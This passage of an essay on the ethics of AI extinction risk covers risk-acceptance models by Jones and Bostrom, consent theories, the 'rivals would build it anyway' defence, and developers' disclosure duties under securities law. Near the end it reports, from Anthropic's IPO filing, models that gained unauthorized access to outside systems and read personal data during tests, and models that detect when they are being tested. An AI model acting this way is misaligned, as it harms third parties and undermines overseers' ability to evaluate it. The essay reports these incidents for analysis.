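The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. Jones starts from the American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption of $40,000. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, well-being in a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. People are now at 6 and could never get past 7, however rich they became. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, for a combined discount rate of 2 percent. If consumption grows at 2 percent a year, *U₀* is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, *U₁* is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. The cut-off is therefore 4.9 percent.

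Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ, for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and for one that also halves the death rate.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth a 10 percent risk of extinction, but better medicine can make that risk acceptable. Putting other death rates into Jones's formula shows that a small improvement is enough. With γ at 2, the risk becomes acceptable once AI cuts the annual death rate from 1 percent to about 0.89 percent, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 112. Extra years don't lose their value as extra money does, because Jones counts them in the same units as the lives at risk.

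Jones doesn't claim to know the right answer, and an earlier model in the same paper shows why he is cautious. In that model, each year of running the AI carries a risk of extinction. With γ at 1 and a risk of 1 percent a year, the planner runs it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. At 2 percent a year, the planner shuts it down at once. Jones calls both percentages "completely made up". Developers' estimates are no more precise than that, so they can't establish whether the actual risk is above or below the level at which the planner would shut the AI down.

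### Bostrom's patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction risk a subject of study, now makes a bolder argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, since everyone alive will die without one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

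(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would still be 33 percent. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent risk is worth taking for an extra four and a half years.

So far the choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is

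*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. For a risk of 10 percent that research halves every year, the answer is about 19 months, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the formula says to launch immediately, because more people would die waiting than the delay would save.

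Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates a case in which the risk is 50 percent and research makes no progress. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is then to launch at once if all future years count equally, but never to launch if they are discounted by 3 percent a year. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, so a developer that cites him in support of speed has to accept the pause as well.

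### What carries these results

Both models assume that the benefits arrive if the AI doesn't kill everyone. Nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would extend life to 112 years, let alone 1,400, and a developer's claim that it will is as speculative as its claim about extinction. The models also assume that whoever decides acts in everyone's interest. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for people who care only about their own survival to accept more. Executives who also stand to gain money and fame have further reasons to accept too much risk.

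Another assumption is that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones admits that his planner is indifferent between 10 percent of people dying for certain and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, and that many people would be more cautious about the second. Bostrom counts only people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this astonishing in a philosopher known for his concern for future generations, and thinks Bostrom can't disown the policy his calculations suggest merely by leaving those generations for later work. Bostrom says his own paper leaves out factors that matter to the overall decision.

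Counting future people doesn't always lower the cut-off, however. When Jones reduces the discount rate so that the distant future counts for more, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth (with γ at 2) falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because longer lives add well-being to every later generation. Few people would accept that result, and it is a better reason to distrust the model at such extremes than to run a 91 percent risk.

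Häggström also doubts that the patient in Bostrom's analogy would want the operation. He writes that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question mad. He cites no survey, but Bostrom concedes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When Bostrom adjusts for this reluctance, the best delays get somewhat longer.

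The surgery analogy fails most clearly on consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and a surgeon who operated anyway would commit a serious wrong, even if he thought the odds were excellent. Even if Bostrom's calculations showed that the risk was worth taking, they wouldn't establish that a company may impose it on eight billion people without asking them.

### Consent and fair shares

Nobody can get individual consent from eight billion people. Giving each person a veto would let one refusal stop any project that affected everyone, including vaccines and power grids. But without a veto people couldn't opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which voters understood the risk. A majority can't waive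 the rights of the people it outvotes, but its approval would be a far better basis for imposing the risk than a board resolution.

Hansson's own theory starts from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because drivers endanger one another and even people who don't drive depend on deliveries and ambulances. The theory could permit a 10 percent risk, but only if each person benefits from the system. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total harms. A subsistence farmer with no claim on Anthropic's profits, and no assurance of receiving the medicines the company hopes for, carries the same risk of extinction as a shareholder. The right of such people can't be overridden until developers or governments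 guarantee them a share of the benefits, and that guarantee would have to be worth a one-in-ten chance of death.

Contractualists reach a similar demand from different premises. On T. M. Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. People who die have a strong complaint, but contractualists disagree about whether that complaint is weaker when death was unlikely. On an *ex post* view, the deaths count in full, however small the chance beforehand. On an *ex ante* view, each person's complaint depends on what they could expect before anyone knew who would die. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the *ex ante* view. For example, if a vaccine protects every child and kills one in a million, each child has reason to accept it beforehand, but the one who dies seems to have a decisive complaint afterwards.

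On the *ex ante* view, whether a 10 percent risk to everyone is acceptable to a given person depends heavily on age. A ten-year-old with 70 years left would need a successful AI to add almost eight years to her life to break even, while a man with nine years left would need it to add only one. A promise of five extra years would therefore be a good bet for him but a bad one for her, and she could reasonably reject it even if the total number of life-years went up. Bostrom likewise accepts that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, but he would give extra weight to the worse-off, which favours speed.

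It is unclear whether the *ex post* view forbids the gamble. If the gamble fails, everyone dies, but patients who die because nobody built the AI also lose their lives, and their complaint is just as serious. Scanlon's method compares individuals one at a time, so the fact that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people can't settle the matter. The view gives a clearer answer when the alternative is a safer AI a few years later, because then a healthy person who dies in the catastrophe loses decades that a short delay might have saved. The patients who die during the delay still have their complaint, and developers owe them a reason for waiting.

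*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, the actual chance of harm, instead of by the chance given what people know. If Bethe was right, the bomb posed no objective risk to the atmosphere, so nobody had a complaint on that ground. That may be the correct verdict on the test in hindsight, but like a fact-relative duty, it doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand.

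### When nobody knows the odds

All these views are harder to apply when the probability is a guess. Precautionary principles exist for such cases, and Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, calls precaution a major policy principle in modern risk management. In its crudest form, the principle is to avoid anything that might cause a catastrophe. That would forbid building AI, because it might kill everyone, and also abandoning it, because AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

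The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this by restricting the principle to cases that meet conditions he takes from John Rawls. People should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes from the other options. Gardiner also requires the feared outcome to be realistic, so that the principle doesn't demand precautions against far-fetched threats.

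AI meets most of these conditions. Forecasters' estimates differ by factors of hundreds, extinction is unacceptable, and a company whose own specialists put its probability at 10 percent can't dismiss it as unrealistic. It is less clear that people care little about the gains. Jones's figures suggest that comfortable people should care little about becoming richer, because infinite wealth would raise their well-being only from 6 to 7, but someone dying of cancer has much more to gain. Gardiner's principle therefore supports delaying AI while safety research is still reducing the risk more strongly than it supports giving up AI permanently, because most people would still get most of the benefits after a delay.

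Disowning its own estimate can help a developer only to a limited extent. If the 10 percent figure is reliable, the risk is about 100 times what HSE would let an industry impose on the public. If it is a wild guess, as Hinton says, the developer is risking everyone's lives without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and Gardiner recommends caution in that situation.

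## The defence that rivals would build it anyway

A developer could accept every comparison with nuclear plants and still deny that it endangers anyone, if its work lowered the total risk or made no difference to it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about itself. In a passage that Lawfare reprints, the company grants that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

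In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others "will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In his November essay, he says a careful company can help by publishing safety techniques for others to adopt, attracting the best staff by behaving responsibly (which forces rivals to do the same), and giving the public better information about the risks. He calls this a "race to the top", and says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

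If all of that is true, Amodei can keep building despite his 25 percent estimate, because stopping would raise the total risk. A coalition statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first". But the defence explains why a company might do both, so the contrast doesn't refute it.

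The two parts of the argument are in tension, though. If rivals could replace a company almost at once, it may not have much influence over them. A company that can change how rivals treat safety can presumably also change how fast they work. Amodei concedes this second point, writing that the race to the top works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei has also changed his mind about how far anyone can slow the technology. In January 2026 he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". By September he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He still considers a complete stop infeasible. Karpf thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable.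 Governments and the leading developers therefore partly determine what rivals will do, so a developer can't treat rivals' behaviour as fixed when deciding how to act.

### A worked example

A commenter in a forum discussion of the Anthropic Institute article *When AI builds itself* pointed out that the defence works only if a company's alignment work is better than its competitors' by enough to outweigh how much it speeds up the whole industry. The defence therefore requires a developer's marginal risk, *M*, to be negative, where *M* is the probability of catastrophe if the developer builds minus the probability if it stops.

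Suppose the total risk is 20 percent if the firm stops. If it builds, it has a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and its greater care would then hold the risk to 12 percent. In the other 70 percent of cases a rival gets there first. Competition from the firm has made that rival hurry, which adds *h* percentage points to the rival's 20. In percentage points,

*M* = 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × (20 + *h*) − 20 = 0.7*h* − 2.4.

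| Points added to rivals' risk (*h*) | Total risk if the firm builds | Marginal risk (*M*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | −2.4 |
| 2 | 19.0% | −1.0 |
| 4 | 20.4% | +0.4 |

A firm that thinks it adds two percentage points to its rivals' risk, when it really adds four, makes the world more dangerous while believing it makes it safer. If the catastrophe is extinction, the firm expects to save 80 million lives but actually raises expected deaths by 32 million. The firm does more harm than good if it adds more than about 3.4 points. It is eight points safer than its rivals, but that helps only when it wins, and it usually doesn't. If the race hurries the firm as much as its rivals, the threshold falls to 2.4 points.

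The sign of *M* doesn't depend on the overall size of these invented numbers, since halving every risk in the example only halves *M*. A stated catastrophe probability, whether 20 percent or 2, therefore can't show whether the speaker's company is raising or lowering the risk.

A firm could also follow instead of leading or stopping. Suppose it drops back far enough that it no longer hurries its rivals, and its chance of being first falls to 15 percent. The total risk is then 0.15 × 12 + 0.85 × 20 = 18.8 percent, slightly lower than the 19 percent it would produce at the front with *h* at 2. So even if building is better than stopping, leading can be worse than following. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic once meant to stay near the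 frontier without accelerating it.

Amodei usually compares the present world with one in which Anthropic never existed, but that comparison doesn't settle whether the company should stop now. A company could have raised the risk by entering the race and still lower it by staying, since its researchers and know-how might otherwise go to less careful rivals. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic around August 2026, comes close to this view. He doubts that the company has been good for the world so far, but thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops. Past acceleration still matters to how much blame the company deserves.

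### What a developer would have to show

To show that *M* is negative, a developer needs evidence of how it affects the speed of the race, the supply of researchers and money, other companies' standards, and the law.

The evidence on speed is mostly unfavourable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. That figure measures the company's own pace, not how much it sped up anyone else. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, believes it sped up others by pushing the frontier forward itself, pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's (a practice called distillation). He offers no measurements, and having just left the company,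 he may be judging it harshly.

In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories, employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic can cite this as proof that its restraint would achieve little. But the pressure on each company comes from the others, so the letter is equally good evidence that Anthropic's speed pushes its rivals. A company in third place could say that the leaders set the pace, but Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning.

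Anthropic's effect on the supply of frontier AI researchers depends on where its staff would otherwise have worked. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours once strongly emphasised that if you turn down a job, somebody else will fill it. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, withdrew much of that emphasis, because a skilled job often stays empty when a candidate refuses it. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that many firms hire everyone who is good enough, so a new recruit displaces nobody. Both were writing about individual careers, but their point also applies to an industry short of top researchers. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Some of them would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, so hiring them would not speed up the race. Others might never have worked on frontier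 AI, and a company that recruits on its reputation for responsibility probably attracts more of these people than its rivals do.

Capital raises the same problem. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes Anthropic as one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up its models, with a valuation of $380 billion by the spring of 2026. Its funding speeds up the race mainly to the extent that investors would not otherwise have put the money into another AI company. Anthropic would have to try to estimate how much of its funding was new to the industry, which nobody outside the company has done.

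### The evidence for a race to the top

The best evidence on the other side is Amodei's account of how standards spread. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. This is plausible, but he is the only source for it, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

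Frontier safety frameworks are the usual example of imitation. Anthropic published one early and its main rivals followed. CA23's critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A participant in the forum discussion *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* doubts that OpenAI would have written its framework without Anthropic, but notes that the evaluation group METR, under an earlier name, probably originated the idea. Dubach objects that companies facing the same regulatory pressure might have adopted similar frameworks anyway. Imitation can also be slow. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, and that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. In the worked example, when a rival copies half of the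 firm's precautions, the total risk falls only if the rival also resists hurrying.

Anthropic has also given up commercial advantages. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's defence that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These sacrifices show that the company acts on its concern about safety, but they lower the total risk only if rivals don't use the time to overtake it. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work when it matters most.

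Efforts to regulate AI have had mixed results. Amodei wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals for regulation and chip export controls. After Anthropic agreed in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry, which he reasonably counts as progress. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. He says the distrust persists because the more charitably the company views its rivals, the harder its own acceleration is to justify. In the worked example, if rivals are only four points more dangerous than the firm instead of eight, the break-even falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic may be underrating its rivals, and cites OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded figures on how well its models predict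 text, with no assurance that others would do the same.

Anthropic has probably raised standards and probably sped up the race. Nobody has measured either effect on the probability of catastrophe to within two percentage points, so nobody knows whether the company has increased or reduced the risk overall. Its defence may be right, but the company is asking other people to bear the risk that it's wrong, so the company should have to produce the evidence.

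### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover takes this excuse seriously and looks for effects it overlooks. In one of his examples, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet all of them go hungry. A developer that adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the total risk is in the same position as one bandit.

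Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's act influences what others do next. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, gives the example of voting for a party that always loses, since each supporter who stays at home may discourage the next. A developer's release can similarly encourage a rival. Glover also distinguishes someone who stops helping to push a car, and so makes the others work harder, from someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. But according to the notes, someone worried about fairness could object to both, because failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it makes no difference. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignores a restraint its rivals observe treats them unfairly, even if it adds very little to the danger.

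Bernard Williams gave a harder case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family, can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams objected that a theory on which George should simply take the job makes him as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself. It also leaves no room for his integrity, the connection between his deepest commitments and his actions.

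Anthropic's account of its rivals matches George's zealous replacement, but George hates the work, whereas Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases. Integrity therefore gives a researcher with George's scruples a good reason to refuse or resign, whoever takes the job afterwards, though it gives no such reason to a company that wants to build. Williams's point about responsibility is more awkward for the company, because it implies that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent a rival from causing one. Williams accepted that consequences can outweigh this difference, and thought that a traveller who could save nineteen captives only by shooting a twentieth should probably shoot. But a developer relying on this exception would need to reduce total risk substantially, and an *M* slightly below zero would not be enough.

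In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity in somebody else's wrongdoing as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. On their view, a complicit act remains wrong in one respect even when it is the best choice overall, as it may be for aid workers who feed refugees in a camp that killers control. A developer trains its own model, so it isn't an accomplice in that, but it may be complicit in what rivals do with techniques they learned from it. If Anthropic knows that others copy its models through distillation, its share of the blame is small because it never wanted them to, though it still has to take reasonable steps to prevent the copying.

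The main problem with this defence is that every developer can offer it at once. Suppose each of three companies truthfully says that if it alone stopped, the other two would finish nearly as fast. None of them makes much difference alone, but together they cause the whole risk, and each excuse is true only because the other two carry on. The defence also brings new companies into the race. OpenAI's founders worried about Google leading the field, and Amodei left OpenAI because, according to Lawfare, he feared the company took the dangers too lightly.

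AI companies can't all be safer than their rivals, even if each believes it is. Groups that overrate their own care are also more likely to enter the race than those that judge themselves accurately, so a company's sincere confidence that it is safer is weak evidence that it is.

### The duties that remain

A developer that could show that its marginal risk is negative would have a good reason not to stop alone. In the worked example, a firm that stopped when *h* was 2 would raise the total risk from 19 to 20 percent. But the developer would still have its other duties.

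The developer would still have to disclose its evidence, because outsiders can't check whether *M* is positive or negative without knowing how large its lead is and how its models behave in tests. It would also still have to take care, because if it cut its safeguards to keep up, the 12 percent in the example would rise towards the rivals' 20 and the reason for building would disappear.

Victims would still have a claim to compensation. When *h* is 2, the firm lowers the total risk by a percentage point but has a 3.6 percent chance of causing the catastrophe itself. A hospital that saves thousands of people still owes damages to a patient its surgeon carelessly injures. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei agrees that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability.

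This defence strengthens a developer's duty to support common rules. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would build it more safely than the competition, but is confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible to "change the circumstances". A company that builds only because its rivals would has to welcome a workable rule that binds them all, even if the rule means losing its lead. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will find this difficult, because any such rule will face reasonable objections and the company may be unable to tell them from self-interested ones.

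## What a developer should disclose, and whether candour is punished

Developers have a duty to disclose because they know things about their models that the people at risk can't find out for themselves. This duty applies whether or not anyone has announced a probability, so Altman owes the public an account of the danger from OpenAI's models even though he declined to give a number. A developer whose leaders have given a number also owes the public an explanation of it.

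### What an informative estimate would contain

Suppose a developer published an estimate of 8 percent for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity before the end of 2036, and said it considered anything from 2 to 20 percent defensible. The 8 percent is the median of anonymous answers from 60 safety researchers. A quarter of them said less than 2 percent and a quarter said more than 20. They assumed that the company would keep its present safeguards and that governments would pass no new laws. Their median estimate of the risk if the company closed tomorrow is 8.5 percent, with most answers between 7 and 10.

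These numbers are invented, but they cover questions that developers' public statements have left open. Because the event and end date are specified, readers can't mistake a ruined economy for extinction, or a ten-year risk for a four-year one. Comparing the risk if the company continues with the risk if it closes gives its marginal risk, −0.5 percentage points on the median answers. Since most researchers put the risk after closure between 7 and 10 percent, the company could plausibly be adding one percentage point to the total risk or removing two. If it published these numbers, the company would be admitting that it doesn't know whether it makes the world safer.

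If the odds depend on how developers behave, as Amodei argues, a developer that publishes an estimate also has to state what behaviour the estimate assumes. The clearest way is to give separate figures for the risk if its safeguards work and if they fail. Suppose its researchers put these at 3 percent and 15 percent. An overall risk of 8 percent then implies that the safeguards have about a 42 percent chance of failing, which most readers would want to know.

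The spread of answers matters because a single figure hides disagreement. A breakdown by seniority would also show whether Marks is right that senior staff worry most. The company should explain that the figure comes from a survey of opinion, and list the test results and incidents that most influenced the answers. The same researchers could also forecast nearer events, such as whether a model will break out of a test environment within a year, so that readers could later check their accuracy.

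None of this takes much work. If each researcher spent half a day on it, it would take 30 working days in total. A developer would have to give some supporting details, such as how a model helped a tester design a pathogen, to a regulator instead of the public, but it could publish the percentage itself, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

### Warning people who can't step aside

A manufacturer can sometimes meet its duty with a warning label, because someone who reads that a ladder tips over on soft ground can put it somewhere else. Even then, the label isn't always enough. The American Law Institute, whose legal summaries courts often follow, wrote in its 1998 restatement of product liability that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

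People who hear an AI developer's warning have far less choice about the risk than someone who reads a warning label on a ladder. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law required Anthropic to warn the people buying its shares, but nobody asked everyone else whether they accepted the risk. Even the investors could avoid only the financial risk, because turning down the shares left them as exposed to a dangerous model as before.

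A public warning is still useful, because voters can demand regulation and engineers can refuse jobs. But it doesn't change the developer's duty to take care, and there is some reason to fear that giving one makes people less careful. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they didn't have to, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Nobody has tested whether AI developers behave the same way, but a company that has warned everyone could easily come to feel that it has done its part.

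### How American securities law treats a probability

The disclosure rules that have drawn the most detailed warnings from a developer so far exist to protect investors. Before a company first sells shares to the American public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's rules require the company to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky, in passages called risk factors. The rules don't require the company to give a probability for any of these risks.

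In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders who had sold before a merger sued Basic, a manufacturer, for publicly denying merger talks while it was holding them. The Supreme Court held that a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. When an event might not happen, judges weigh its probability together with its magnitude.

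A catastrophe that would ruin the company but leave most people alive easily passes this test. The final terms of Anthropic's offering were 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A 10 percent chance of an event that makes the shares worthless is an expected loss of $8.30 a share, or $8.1 billion in all. Even a 1 percent chance is an expected loss of more than $800 million.

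Extinction is harder to fit into investor disclosure. An investor who buys government bonds instead of Anthropic shares would die too, so the chance of extinction gives him no financial reason to prefer the bonds. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) suggested that competent lawyers could call a warning of extinction either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error. Meredith Ervine (2026), who writes for a securities-law blog, asked who would be left to sue, but still thought it would be strange for AI companies to promise investors a transformed world without mentioning a danger that their chief executives discuss in public.

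A company doesn't have to disclose a fact merely because it is material. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored high-sulphur fuel oil and had not told investors about a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its share price later fell about 41 percent when customers gave up storage space. Moab Partners, an investor, sued under part of Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud. The Supreme Court held unanimously that private investors can use that part against half-truths but not against pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor's example of a half-truth was a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert. If he told them nothing, that would be a pure omission.

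A developer tells investors a half-truth if it says it is confident its next model will be safe but omits that its own safety team puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent. Investors could sue over that statement under Rule 10b-5(b), but they would have to prove that the developer misled them deliberately or recklessly. If the developer says nothing about safety, they have no claim under that provision, however alarming the team's estimate.

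Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter, but it applies only to registration statements. It covers false statements of material fact, omissions that make the document misleading, and omissions of material facts that the SEC's rules require. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company can't escape liability by showing that it was careful, although its directors and underwriters can. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from private suits, but not those made in IPOs.

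A probability of catastrophe is an opinion, and the Supreme Court ruled on opinions in registration statements in *Omnicare* (2015). A sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion. A developer would therefore be fairly safe if it published the 8 percent estimate above with its method and the dissenting views, but not if it wrote only "we believe the risk is low" while knowing that its own specialists disagreed.

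Section 11 still protects only buyers of the shares, and no buyer can recover more than the offering price. Anthropic could therefore owe at most $81.3 billion on the 980 million shares, or about $10 for each person alive. People harmed by a model would receive none of it unless they owned shares.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed publicly for its IPO on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's IPO. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

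ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central warning, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic calls its own safeguards "incomplete" and says people have already circumvented them, which makes that condition less reassuring.

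The filing is most informative about what has already happened. Mills reports that, during cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems, and that one of them used a password it had found to take administrator control and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Such detail is partly a legal precaution. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company because it had described security failures as only a possibility after discovering one.

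Anthropic also admitted that it may not be able to measure the danger. The Straits Times (2026), reporting on a September draft in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quotes the company as saying that models may detect when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Claude models increasingly perform the company's research, including its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. These admissions would help anyone trying to judge Hubinger's 10 percent.

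But the filing appears to give no probability of catastrophe. The press coverage quotes none, and Nolan paired the warning with a figure from Amodei's public remarks. She described his 10 to 25 percent as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", a narrower event than the one he had described. If Anthropic had stated and defined its own estimate, journalists would have had less need to supply one.

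The amendments don't seem to have filled the gap. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the first amendment, on 2 November, added third-quarter results and raised the company's commitment to Google's cloud service from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. It also added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This shows that the company can revise a safety disclosure within a week. It also shows that companies are much more precise about money than about catastrophe, although they can base spending figures on contracts and have nothing comparable for extinction.

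Anthropic's staff have been much blunter than its filing. Hubinger, the bluntest, admitted that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In January Amodei called it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. In the filing, Anthropic attributes concerns to unnamed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

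He is right about the tone, but a lawsuit based on it would probably fail. Anthropic did warn of existential risk in plain terms, and Hubinger's and Amodei's statements were already part of the total mix of information when investors bought. The missing plan is more serious. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business strategy is to have AI improve itself, so an investor would want to know that the head of alignment science sees no plan for making the result safe. The coverage quotes nothing that direct from the filing, but the company could also reply that Hubinger had already said it publicly.

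The September draft also omitted how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to The Straits Times. The company had said elsewhere that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power in a sample week in July. Including that figure would have been easy and would have helped readers judge how much the firm contributes to reducing the risk.

Anthropic has a reason to disclose more than investors need. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. If AI could kill everyone, the company must weigh everyone's interests. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty.

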